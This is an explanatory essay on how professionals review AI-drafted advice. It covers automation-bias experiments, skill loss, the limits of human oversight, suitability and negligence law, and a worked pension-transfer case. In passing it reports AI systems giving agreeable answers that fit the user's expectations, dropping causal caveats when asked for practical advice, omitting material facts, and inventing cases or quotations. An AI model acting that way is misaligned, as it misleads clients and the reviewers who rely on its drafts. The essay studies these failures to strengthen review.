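The reviewer can protect herself by forming her own view before she opens the draft, but this takes up much of the time the system was meant to save. Another option is to change what the system shows her. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 cases using a language model. They improved most when it set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. But explanations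 are not a dependable remedy, because in other experiments they have increased people's trust in wrong answers. Worledge and colleagues therefore chose quotations from the file, which a reader can check without trusting the model's account of its own reasoning.

People tend to take clumsy writing as a sign of careless work, but a language model writes equally well whether or not it is right, so reviewers lose that warning. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three AI systems on 60 problems in Indian contract law and counted the answers that were wrong but highly confident. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, gave such answers to 6.7% of the problems and Meta AI to 31.7%. Meta AI's average confidence in its answers was 9.1 out of 10.

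Checking that a cited case exists catches only invented cases. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that American public defenders found misleading summaries harder to spot. One had used research tools that cited real cases for principles they did not support, and discovered this only by reading the cases. People can also start out wary of AI answers and gradually come to trust the polished text. *The siren's song of GenAI*, in the Australian lawyers' magazine LSJ, describes a University of Wollongong study of this "verification drift".

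Rare errors are easier to miss because most of the reviewer's checks find nothing. In Biro's simulation, 14 of the 18 drafts were sound, and the researchers suggest that this made the doctors less vigilant. A good system in everyday use might make a serious error in one draft in a hundred, so a reviewer could go days without seeing one.

When a system improves, its reviewers may catch a smaller share of its errors even though fewer errors reach clients. In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong and the reviewer catches 60, so 40 wrong drafts reach clients. The firm then buys a system that gets only 20 wrong, and the reviewer, now less alert, catches four. Only 16 wrong drafts reach clients, but the reviewer's catch rate has fallen from 60% to 20%. A firm therefore can't use a low rate of client complaints as evidence that its reviewers are paying attention.

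Time pressure makes each of these problems worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarises older research in which people given automated advice were especially likely to skip their own checks when they had a lot to think about. A firm that buys AI to save labour may also give each reviewer more drafts, even though proper review takes time. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a doctor about 60% as long as a complete text consultation, and reviewers described it as hard work.

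Tiredness may also have affected the results of a 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota. About 100 law students had already worked for nearly three hours when they had 20 minutes to revise a memo with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weaker memos often improved and stronger ones sometimes got worse, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The lowest-scoring memos gained nearly two points and the highest lost as many as eight, according to the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas. Some of this would probably have happened without AI, because work with an unusually high mark tends to score closer to the average the next time. The professors still advise lawyers not to turn to AI when they are tired or very short of time, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*.

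Even an alert and unhurried reviewer can miss an omission, because the page contains nothing to check. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, contrasts omissions with errors that appear in the text. A lawyer can look up an invented citation, but she can find a missing controlling case only by redoing the research. Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot satisfy a lawyer's duty, even in principle.

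Reviewers can still catch some omissions. An experienced reviewer knows what a document of this kind usually contains, and g-AMIE's reviewers often added tests or urgent referrals that a note had left out. A checklist can also help by showing missing information as a blank field. In the £80,000 case, a box for "spending planned in the next five years" would have prompted someone to ask about the building work. But a checklist helps only with omissions that the firm has anticipated.

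Reviewers catch errors best when they already know what the text should say. A clinician who edits a note of her own consultation, for example, remembers what the patient said. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But the paper also found that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

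Current models also leave out caveats, especially when asked for advice. Okumura gave four models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, statistics that were too weak to establish causation. The models avoided a causal conclusion in at least 91.7% of trials when asked for academic scrutiny, but in only between 6.7% and 18.3% when asked for practical advice. A short follow-up asking them to reconsider the causal relationship restored the caution in most cases. The scenarios concerned companies adopting AI, but a letter recommending an investment because of its past returns could contain the same error. The reviewer would then see a confident recommendation without the caveats the model gives when the question is academic.

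### Experience in the profession and practice in checking AI

Wrong AI advice can mislead even very experienced reviewers, though less often than inexperienced ones. The clearest test of this was an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated around 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced rated 19.8% correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%.

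Experience therefore reduced errors, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right. The suggestions were simulated and the error rate was high, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary practice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. This is another reason to have a specialist review specialist advice, as pension transfer rules already require.

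Checking AI output is a separate skill, and there is less evidence about how people acquire it. The doctors in Qazi's 2025 trial had taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output, but the planted errors still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, only that it was not enough. A general warning may do even less. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that 81.6% knew that submitting invented cases could put them in contempt of court, but 71.1% had no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

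Reviewers seem to get more help from information about the particular draft. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three models from different developers. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

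A firm could copy this fairly cheaply, but the planted errors probably make the method look more effective than it is. The researchers changed correct advice into wrong advice, so other models had a good chance of disagreeing with it. If several models share a natural error, perhaps because they learned from the same outdated guidance, they may all agree and the reviewer will see a green light. The ratings also don't help when none of the models was given a relevant fact, such as the building work in the £80,000 case.

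In ordinary work, reviewers rarely learn which errors they missed, so years of approving drafts may make them more confident without making them better at catching errors.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Research gives limited support for the idea that a professional and an AI system together outperform either one alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person was the stronger of the two and to worsen them when the AI was.

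*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference too small to be reliable. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access made little use of a model that diagnosed more accurately than they did, which is the reverse of automation bias.

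Results were more encouraging in the Los Angeles study. Averaged across the seven requirements, unaided students were right about 88% of the time, the assistant alone about 93% and the aided students about 94%. The aided students' small lead over the assistant was not statistically significant. Worledge and colleagues suggest that people and the assistant made different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's. On one requirement, whether the sum requested matched the original claim, the assistant alone did better than the aided students.

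A reviewer is most likely to improve the advice when she has information that the system lacks. Most of these experiments gave reviewers little opportunity to do this, because they and the AI worked from the same written case. An adviser may remember the client mentioning a builder, an advantage that doctors reading a vignette did not have. If she only rereads the system's summary, she loses that advantage, and as models improve she becomes more likely to replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one. Whether her review helps overall depends on how many errors she catches, how many false corrections she makes and how serious each of them is.

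### Loss of skill and the training of future reviewers

Professionals who rely on AI may gradually lose the skill they need to check it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) found some evidence of this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time before the centres adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload might explain part of the fall. The task was also visual, so the result may not apply to tasks such as drafting a letter.

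The earlier stages of the Minnesota trial were more encouraging, at least over a single session. Before the revision exercise, one group used AI to summarise unfamiliar legal sources and the other did not. In a closed-book test straight afterwards, the two groups averaged almost the same score, 3.86 and 3.88 out of six. The AI group then wrote better memos without AI. However, Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas cites Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, as saying that this advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the first summary, which the students could consult while writing. Using AI had given the students better notes, but there was no sign that it had improved their legal skills.

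Trials lasting a few hours can't show how working this way for ten years affects someone. For trainees, much of the concern still rests on opinion. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns, based on viewpoint articles and surveys, that convenient, fluent answers may encourage less experienced learners to accept a conclusion too early.

The warning is plausible because professionals have usually learned to review advice by writing it. A junior adviser writes letters, a senior one corrects them, and after several hundred letters the junior adviser can tell when something is missing. If AI writes the letters, the firm will lose the practice that trained its current reviewers. It may not notice for years, because those reviewers can still catch errors. The previous section suggested that people should approve only advice they could have written themselves. A trainee who has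 never written any cannot meet that standard, however many drafts she has read. Firms could have trainees write a share of their letters before seeing the AI's version, then compare the two. This takes time, but it also gives trainees practice in disagreeing with the system.

### Ben Green's criticism of oversight rules

If reviewers miss so many errors, requiring human review may do harm by making an unreliable system look safe. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made this argument about government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that let public bodies use algorithms, for example to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend, provided a person oversees the decisions.

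Green starts from evidence that people oversee algorithms badly, both accepting wrong recommendations and overriding right ones. If so, requiring human oversight gives little protection to the people the decisions affect. It still gives the public body a reason to adopt a system that it could not have justified otherwise, and when something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the official who approved the decision rather than on those who bought and sold the system. Green would require the public body to show beforehand that the algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

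Similarly, Williams found that the official documents on AI in New York's courts call for error rates and lists of tasks for which lawyers should not use AI, but nobody has produced this evidence. The rules rely instead on training, checklists and a duty of careful review. Much of the burden falls on people with few resources. Legal aid programmes have to track their own error rates, and people without a lawyer may have the same duty as lawyers to check AI-assisted filings.

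One answer to Green is that catching errors is only part of a reviewer's job. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price share much of his concern but list other roles for a person, such as justifying a decision, treating those it affects with dignity and accepting responsibility for it. A client may reasonably want a human adviser for these reasons even if the adviser catches few errors. But a firm that keeps a reviewer for these reasons shouldn't tell clients that the reviewer makes the advice accurate.

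A stronger reply is to compare human review of AI with the review that preceded it. Staff at the Los Angeles court, working without AI, approved defective claims because they had four minutes for each case. Without the assistant, the students would have been slower and less accurate. This comparison weakens Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but it supports his remedy. Worledge and colleagues tested the assistant and its users together before any court relied on them, which is roughly the evidence he wants public bodies to produce.

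Professional firms also differ from the public bodies Green studied. A licensed adviser can lose her livelihood over bad advice, and the FCA also holds the firm and its senior managers responsible, so it is harder to blame only the person who signed the letter. The threat of punishment may make reviewers more careful, but it does not help them find facts that a draft left out. Biro's doctors were licensed too, although no real patient depended on their replies.

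Green's criticism therefore applies to a firm that justifies an AI system by pointing to its reviewers without knowing what share of errors they catch. The criticism is much weaker against a firm that has measured this for the same system and kind of advice, and limits the system's use based on the results.

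## Checking that advice suits the client

A firm can divide a suitability review into specific points, like those the law students in Los Angeles checked. The reviewer asks whether the request falls within the service, whether the client's facts are complete and consistent, and whether the recommendation follows from them. She then looks for cheaper or simpler alternatives and compares the reasons in the letter with the file. She checks the facts before the recommendation because a recommendation can follow logically from facts that are wrong.

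A hypothetical client, aged 62, has £180,000 in a personal pension he took out in 1990 and will need £12,000 a year from it when he stops work in three years. He asks a UK firm how to invest the money until then. The firm's AI system has a summary of his circumstances and a risk questionnaire that rated him "adventurous". It drafts a letter recommending that he transfer to a new pension and put 80% of the money in shares. The letter doesn't mention that his old policy has a guaranteed annuity rate, the insurer's promise to turn the pension into an income for life at a fixed rate, whatever the market offers when he retires. He would lose this guarantee by transferring.

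### Legal tests in the UK, the US and Australia

In the FCA's handbook, the UK's suitability rules are in COBS 9A, which covers most investment services and insurance-based investments, and COBS 9, which covers pensions and other life policies. Under both, the firm needs a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation meets the client's objectives and that the client could bear the losses and has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks. If the firm can't get the information it needs to judge this, it must not make a recommendation. The Consumer Duty also requires the firm to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives.

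These rules will change in June 2027. In March 2026, the FCA's *CP26/10* (2026) proposed merging the two chapters and asking advisers to consider "sufficient" rather than "necessary" information about the client. The final rules, published on 2 December in the FCA's *PS26/27* (2026), make it easier to advise on a single decision without a full review of the client's finances. *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* (Wraight, 2026) reports that advice must still be suitable, clearly explained and in the customer's interests.

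American law applies one of two standards, depending on the kind of firm. A broker-dealer, which earns its money from transactions, must follow the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest. When it makes a recommendation, it must act in the retail customer's best interest and may not put its own interests first. It must also understand the product's risks, rewards and costs, and consider reasonably available alternatives. An investment adviser owes the client a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty of care and loyalty, throughout the relationship. Depending on their agreement, the adviser may have to keep monitoring the investments after the client buys them.

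In Australia, anyone who gives a retail client personal advice must act in the client's best interests. ASIC explains that the law includes a "safe harbour", a list of steps that advisers can follow to show they have met this duty. Separate duties require advisers to give appropriate advice, to put the client's interests ahead of their own, and to warn the client if they have based the advice on incomplete or inaccurate information. If software rather than an individual gives the advice, these duties fall on the firm that offers it.

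The pension letter would probably fail under any of these regimes. Adding a warning would not make it compliant in Australia, because advice to give up a valuable guarantee is hard to call appropriate when the adviser hasn't considered the guarantee.

### Requests outside the scope of the service

ASIC expects an automated service to tell clients at the start what it does and does not advise on. In one of its examples, a client with $7,500 in savings uses an online tool that builds portfolios of exchange-traded funds. The tool tells him that it won't advise on whether he should repay debt, keep a cash reserve or add to his pension instead. He must accept this limit before continuing, and the tool then uses his answers to check that the service suits him. ASIC wants clients to show actively that they are seeking the advice on offer, and does not consider fine print enough.

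The service should also turn some people away. If an investment tool doesn't cover mortgages, ASIC expects the provider to tell clients so and ask whether they want advice about repaying one. The provider should screen out clients who say yes, because the tool can't give that advice. ASIC is more likely to scrutinise a service in which every client ends up with a recommendation. The same test is useful for AI-drafted advice. If a system has produced 3,000 letters and never referred a client elsewhere, the firm should check whether its screening works.

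ASIC wrote these filters for automated advice but asks firms that combine software with human advisers to consider them too. Those firms may need the filters more now than in 2016. A rule-based portfolio tool could not write a letter about divorce or inheritance tax, but a language model can draft a plausible one on either, so the firm itself has to limit which topics the system covers.

The pension client asked only how to invest his money, but the draft recommends transferring out of a policy with a guarantee. UK law generally requires a client to take regulated advice before such a transfer if the benefits are worth more than £30,000, and the firm needs specific permission to give that advice. The reviewer can therefore stop at this first check and either refer the transfer to a colleague who handles such cases or limit the letter to the funds available inside his existing policy.

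From June 2027, more UK firms may choose to limit their advice. The FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service's *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice* confirms that these firms need to consider only the information relevant to that advice. The ombudsman, which decides customers' complaints, would generally not regard limited advice as unfair if the firm explained the limit clearly and followed the rules and the Consumer Duty. Limiting advice should make it cheaper, but makes accidental omissions harder to spot. If the file doesn't mention the client's other savings, the reviewer can't tell whether the firm left them out on purpose or the AI system lost them. A written list of the subjects the firm chose to exclude would show which.

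A firm that limits the scope of its advice still has to consider the facts that decide the question within that scope. It may be able to advise on this pension without reviewing the client's house insurance, but it must consider the guarantee, which is part of the pension he asked about.

### Complete and consistent facts

UK firms may generally rely on what clients tell them unless they know the information is clearly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete. This rule protects them less when an AI system prepares the file, because the system's summary may leave out something the client did tell the firm, such as a pension guarantee. The reviewer therefore has to compare the summary with its sources, including the recording, the client's own forms and the documents from the pension provider.

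She also has to look for facts missing from all of them. FPSB's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Financial Planning* (2026), a guidance note from the international standards body for financial planners, warns that AI may omit material information without any sign of the omission. Under the note, a planner who uses AI to gather client information should verify that it is complete and discuss it with the client. For an old pension, she could start by listing what the file should contain, such as guarantees, exit charges, death benefits and the dates on which any guarantee applies. The year 1990 suggests a possible guarantee, because insurers sold many policies with guaranteed annuity rates before the end of that decade.

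ASIC gives firms three ways to deal with inconsistent answers. The service can point out the inconsistency, provide more information and let the client change his answers. Someone can contact him to clarify what he meant. Or the service can filter him out. Letting him change his answers is the cheapest option, but it may teach him which answers produce a recommendation. A reviewer who has the client's telephone number should usually call him. She should not pick the more plausible answer herself or have the AI system reconcile the two, since either would make the file consistent without establishing what the client meant.

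The pension client scored as adventurous on the questionnaire, but he needs an income in three years. A form might not flag this apparent inconsistency. Both can be true, because his attitude to risk is how he feels about losses, while his ability to bear them depends on his other income and savings. A client may be relaxed about a fall in the stock market and still be unable to pay the rent after one. The system used the questionnaire to assess both his attitude to risk and his ability to bear losses.

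The new UK rules should lead firms to rely less on such scores. The FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service say that firms do not need complex psychometric tests or detailed questionnaires to assess attitude to risk. But if a firm drops the questionnaire and has AI infer the client's attitude from a conversation, the reviewer will need the client's actual words, because a remark like "I don't mind a bit of risk" is weak support for putting £144,000 in shares.

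### From the facts to the recommendation

FPSB expects planners to validate calculations that AI has helped with. The draft omits the most important one, which is how much the client would lose if shares fell. The recommendation would put £144,000 in shares, which is 80% of his £180,000 pension. A 30% fall in shares would cost him £43,200, or 24% of the pension, and leave him £136,800. The investments would then have to grow by almost 32% to recover the loss, and he may have less than three years to wait.

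To see the effect on his income, suppose the old policy guarantees an annuity rate of 9% at 65 and the market rate when he retires is 7%. The table leaves out charges and assumes the money not in shares keeps its value.

| What happens before he turns 65 | Pension at 65 | Annuity rate | Income a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| He keeps the old policy and its value does not change | £180,000 | 9% | £16,200 |
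| He transfers and shares do not change | £180,000 | 7% | £12,600 |
| He transfers and shares fall 30% | £136,800 | 7% | £9,576 |
| He transfers and shares rise 30% | £223,200 | 7% | £15,624 |

The fall would leave him £2,424 a year short of the £12,000 he needs. Even after a 30% rise in shares, he would get less income than the guarantee would pay on a pension that had not grown. At the market rate, an income of £16,200 would cost about £231,400, so the guarantee is worth around £51,400 to a client who intends to use it. He would lose that value on the day of the transfer, and it is more than he would lose in the crash.

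Holding shares could make sense because a man of 65 may live another 25 years, and if he leaves the money invested and draws from it gradually, much of it has time to recover from a fall. But £12,000 is 6.7% of his pension, which is a lot to withdraw every year, and after the fall it would be 8.8%. If he had to sell shares at low prices to pay himself in the first few years, he would have fewer left when prices recovered. An adviser might still reasonably recommend some shares, but would need a better reason than a questionnaire score to recommend 80%.

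There can also be good reasons to give up a guarantee. It may apply only on one date, or only to an income that his wife would not receive after his death. If he is seriously ill, he may prefer to take cash. The reviewer has to establish that someone compared what he would give up with what he would get.

### Cheaper and simpler alternatives

For this client, the simplest alternative is to leave the pension where it is. If the old policy charges 0.6% a year and the new one 1.1%, the transfer costs him an extra £900 a year before he gains anything. He might also be able to move to safer funds within the old policy, or keep it and use other savings to invest in shares.

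Regulation Best Interest requires American brokers to consider reasonably available alternatives, and the UK's COBS 9A rules require firms to assess whether an equivalent product would suit the client, taking cost and complexity into account. An AI-drafted letter may compare three funds and still fail this check, because the system chose which three to compare. FPSB advises planners to consider whether an AI model's assumptions, or the range of alternatives it covers, conceal a conflict of interest. For example, a system that searches only products that pay the firm a fee will never recommend that the client make no change.

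The reviewer should ask for the full list of options the system considered and look for what is missing. *AI can assist at every planning stage, but advisers remain accountable*, an article on the FPSB note in the South African trade publication Moonstone, similarly concludes that a planner who confirms every fact in an answer may still have to question its assumptions and omissions.

If the list contains only new pensions, the reviewer can reasonably ask the system for more alternatives, but her wording will affect the answer. FPSB warns that AI may give agreeable answers that fit the user's expectations. If she asks why the transfer is better than staying, she will probably get a list of the transfer's advantages. She should ask for the case for staying, then check it against the policy document herself.

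### Reasons that match the file

In the UK, a suitability report has to set out the client's needs, why the firm considers the recommendation suitable and its possible disadvantages. The reviewer should be able to trace each stated reason to something in the file. Suppose a client's pension letter contains the sentence "You told us that you are comfortable with significant falls in value." In the questionnaire, he ticked "agree" beside a statement about accepting ups and downs over the long term. He said nothing about significant falls, and his time horizon is only three years.

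A wrong reason matters even if the recommendation is right, because the client uses the reasons to decide whether to accept the recommendation. If the letter says that he can afford to lose a quarter of his pension, he may notice that he can't, but he has little to disagree with if it says only that the fund matches his risk profile.

Long letters make this comparison harder. Freshfields (2026), in a note on the FCA's consultation, says firms collect more information than they need and write lengthy suitability reports, largely to protect themselves against later challenge. AI could make the problem worse because producing an extra ten pages takes almost no extra work. The FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service support shorter reports and say that length alone does not determine whether a firm has met its obligations. A firm may also refer the client to risk warnings it has already given him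 clearly, instead of repeating them. The reviewer then has to open those documents too, because an AI system may refer to a warning that the client never received.

### Where each error comes to light

A careful reviewer could find several of the pension letter's errors at her desk, but not the most expensive one. The table lists what she needs to find each error.

| Error | What she needs to find it |
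|---|---|
| The letter recommends 80% in shares for money he needs in three years | The draft, if it states both |
| It gives no loss in pounds and relies on one questionnaire score | The draft |
| It treats one mild answer as acceptance of large losses | The completed questionnaire |
| It omits the guaranteed annuity rate | The 1990 policy document, or a reply from the insurer |
| It compares only new pensions | The system's list of options |
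| It assumes that he has other savings to fall back on | A conversation with the client |
| It assumes that he will want flexible withdrawals | A conversation with the client |

The draft might even distract her from the guarantee. After she notices the 80% and reduces it to 40%, she may feel that her review is complete because she has sensibly corrected a serious error. The client would then be in a safer fund but would still lose his guarantee.

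The client may not know about the guarantee either. People forget the terms of policies they bought 36 years ago, and an annual statement may not mention them prominently. If the file has no policy document, the reviewer should have someone write to the insurer before the firm recommends a transfer. The client has three years, so there is time to wait for a reply even if it takes weeks.

ASIC warns against "tick-a-box" reviews. A reviewer could tick "risk profile assessed", "recommendation matches risk profile" and "charges disclosed" without checking whether the advice suits the client. ASIC expects the reviewer to assess all the information, form her own view of the quality of the advice and seek more information where appropriate. She can still use a checklist if it asks for evidence. For example, "Which page of the policy document deals with guarantees?" is a better prompt than "Guarantees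 checked?" because she has to open the document to answer it.

### Forming a view before reading the draft

A reviewer who hasn't met the client has good reason to look at the facts before reading the draft, because a plausible draft can steer even qualified people towards its conclusion.

Before opening the draft, the reviewer can write three short answers rather than a full letter of her own: what the money is for, when the client needs it, and how much he could lose before his plans fail. For the pension client, she might write "income for life, age 65, not much". An 80% allocation to shares would then stand out immediately. She should take her answers from the source documents, because answers based on the system's summary will have the same gaps as the summary. From the summary alone, she would probably object to the shares but not know about the guarantee.

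This takes longer, perhaps twenty minutes instead of the five the firm expected, and a reviewer with a strong opinion may resist a better one. The AI system might have found a tax rule she had forgotten, so when she disagrees with the draft, she should return to the file rather than assume the draft is wrong.

It is sensible to require reviewers to form their own view before reading the AI's draft when the client can't easily reverse the advice, as with a pension transfer, or will need the money soon. For a routine letter about topping up a savings account, a reviewer could reasonably start with the draft and check its facts against the file. A firm could also try both approaches on a batch of old cases with known errors, to see whether reviewers catch more of them when they take the extra time to form a view first.

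### When to contact the client

The reviewer should contact the client when a fact that could change the recommendation is missing, contradictory or merely inferred by the AI system. For example, if the system has guessed that the client's wife has her own pension, someone needs to ask him before he relies on the advice. The reviewer does not need to ask about details that would not change the recommendation, such as his middle name.

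She should also call when the advice is hard to reverse or the client may not have understood what he agreed to. A customer who describes himself as adventurous and then asks whether his money is "safe in there" has probably misunderstood the questionnaire. A recent bereavement or serious illness is another reason to call, because people under strain can answer every question on a form accurately and still be in no state to decide.

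ASIC considers it good practice to confirm, before finalising automated advice, that the client's details are accurate and up to date and that the client is ready to receive the advice. This matters online because people try out different figures to see what happens. A firm can check the details behind AI-drafted advice in the same way by sending the client a one-page list of the facts it used.

Asking a client to check a list of facts is a good way to catch wrong entries but a poor way to catch missing ones. A client who is 62 and has £180,000 in a pension will confirm both facts, even if the list leaves out something important. Asking an open question, such as "What will you live on when you stop work?", works better because it could bring out a plan to sell the house, an ill wife or a son who expects a loan, none of which has a box on the form. The person who asks should know enough about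 pensions to follow up on the answer, so the firm should be wary of having another AI system make this call.

### Records of a real review

To show that a reviewer checked the advice, the record needs to contain something she could not have produced without checking it. She can click "approve" without reading the letter. The firm's software may also show that she had the letter open for eleven minutes, but she could have spent most of that time doing something else.

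An adviser who rejects or amends a letter can fairly easily record why. An adequate note on a pension case might read: "Rejected draft. Page 6 of the policy guarantees 9% at 65, and a transfer would end this. Called client on 14 May. He wants a fixed income and has no other savings. New letter keeps the policy." The note identifies the document, the conversation and the reason, so a second adviser could check all three in a few minutes.

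A review is harder to prove when the reviewer approves the advice unchanged, because she leaves no corrections. The firm could ask her to write down the most likely way the advice might be wrong, and what she read or heard that satisfied her it was not. For a sound pension letter, she might note that the plan would be unsuitable if the client needed cash early, but that the client had confirmed £40,000 in savings. If she wrote the same sentence on every file, her manager would have good reason to doubt her reviews.

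The firm should also keep the draft exactly as the reviewer saw it, the final letter, the source documents and the version of the AI system that produced the draft. ASIC expects firms to keep records of changes to their algorithms over the past seven years, and Australian firms must keep for the same period evidence that they have met the best interests duty. Keeping the version is harder when a supplier controls the language model, because the supplier may replace or withdraw it without the firm's agreement. In *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*, the law firm Foot Anstey advises that supplier contracts should give firms the information they need to meet their obligations and let them audit the system. If a firm can't keep the model, it can still keep the model's instructions, its inputs and the draft.

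Many firms may have no settled policy on checking AI-generated advice. Moonstone reports that in an FPSB survey of 6,206 planners in 24 territories, 45% said their firm had a policy or guidance on AI, and another 18% said one was in development.

Keeping better records could bring back the defensive paperwork that the FCA is trying to reduce. The firm can limit this by recording the judgements that decided the advice rather than commenting on every paragraph. The FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service say that, when considering a complaint, the ombudsman will look at the suitability report alongside the other information and disclosures the customer received. A short note made at the time, with a page number and the client's own words, is likely to help the firm more than a long standard form.

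The reviewer should write the note herself, because an AI system could easily generate a convincing account of a review from the draft and the file, including page numbers. A busy firm may be tempted to let it, but then the record would not show whether anyone had read the policy.

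## Checking that advice meets the duty of care

The suitability rules apply only to financial advice, but a client of any of the five professions can sue for negligence if careless advice harms them. The client has to prove that the adviser owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss for which a court can award damages.

The firm owed the pension client a duty of care because it had agreed to advise him. Approving the AI-drafted letter that overlooked his guaranteed annuity rate was probably a breach, since a competent adviser would have asked whether a policy from 1990 carried a guarantee. He would still have to show that he would have kept the policy if someone had told him about the guarantee. If he would have taken the cash anyway, the mistake made no difference and his claim would fail.

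English courts also ask what the advice was for. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), an accountancy firm wrongly told a building society that it could use an accounting method to keep swings in the value of its interest-rate contracts out of its results. The society later had to close the contracts at a loss of more than £30 million. The Supreme Court held the firm liable because the advice was meant to protect the society from the risk of such a loss, but halved the damages because the society was also at fault.

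### The Bolam and Bolitho tests

In 1954, a London hospital gave John Bolam electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Doctors disagreed at the time about whether to use relaxants. The judge in *Bolam v Friern Hospital* (1957) told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors in his field accepts as proper, even if other doctors would do something else. Bolam lost the case, and courts have since applied the test to other professions.

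*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) limited how far courts must defer to expert opinion. A doctor failed to attend a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties, and the boy suffered brain damage. She argued that she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, and an expert supported that choice. The House of Lords accepted her argument and the family lost, but it also held that a judge may reject a body of expert opinion that can't withstand logical analysis. The judges expected such rejections to be rare.

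The test is different for explaining risk. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), doctors have had to tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. A High Court judge took a similar approach to investment advice in *O'Hare v Coutts* (2016). A reviewer can therefore defend her choice of fund, but not a missing risk warning, by showing that other competent advisers would have done the same.

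In the United States, each state has its own law, but the usual standard is the skill and knowledge normally found among members of the profession in good standing. Juries decide whether the professional met it, generally after hearing expert testimony. The closest match to Bolam is Pennsylvania's "two schools of thought" rule, which protects a doctor who followed a treatment that a considerable number of respected professionals accept.

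### What a reasonable reviewer has to do

No English court appears to have decided a client's negligence claim over AI-drafted advice that a professional had approved. American cases have mostly concerned court filings. Judges will therefore have to reason from older cases about professionals who checked someone else's work.

One of the closest cases is *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*. A junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, so the blood oxygen readings were wrong. He asked a more senior doctor to check the X-ray, who missed the mistake. In 1986 the Court of Appeal held that the junior had met his duty by asking for the check, and that the senior doctor was negligent. It judged each doctor by the post he held and made no allowance for inexperience. Two years later the House of Lords ordered a new trial, because the baby's blindness had several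 possible causes and nobody had shown that excess oxygen caused it.

If the AI system takes the junior's place, the reviewer is in the senior doctor's position, and there is no junior to share the blame. Judges and professional bodies already compare AI to a junior, but the comparison may lead reviewers to check too little. When a trainee quotes legislation, a supervisor can usually rely on the wording and concentrate on the argument, because the trainee has nearly always copied it from somewhere. A language model can make up the text it presents as a quotation.

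Bolam is also hard to apply to a task this new. A reviewer might show that most firms check AI-drafted letters against the system's own summary of the client's file, and that she did the same. A court could accept this as common practice, or use Bolitho to reject it because a reviewer can't tell from a summary what it leaves out. Rejection seems more likely if she could easily have opened the original documents.

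Professional guidance will probably influence whether a court finds that the duty of care was met. Courts treat it as evidence of what competent professionals do, but they aren't bound by it. Under most of this guidance, the reviewer should use a source other than the AI system to check the points the advice depends on, and should check more carefully when a mistake would do more harm.

Several questions remain open. Does a firm that reviews only a sample of its letters breach its duty to a client whose letter nobody read? Does a reviewer who signs without access to the recording breach her own duty, or is only the firm at fault? If a firm has measured how many errors its reviewers miss, can a client use that figure against the firm?

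### Opening the cited authority

Lawyers have the clearest rules because unchecked AI research has repeatedly reached the courts. The leading English case is the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). A pupil barrister, still in training, drafted a homeless man's claim against the council and cited five cases that do not exist. She also wrote that the Housing Act "requires" a council to house someone while it reviews its decision, but the Act uses the word "may". She denied using AI to draft it, and the court never established where the cases came from.

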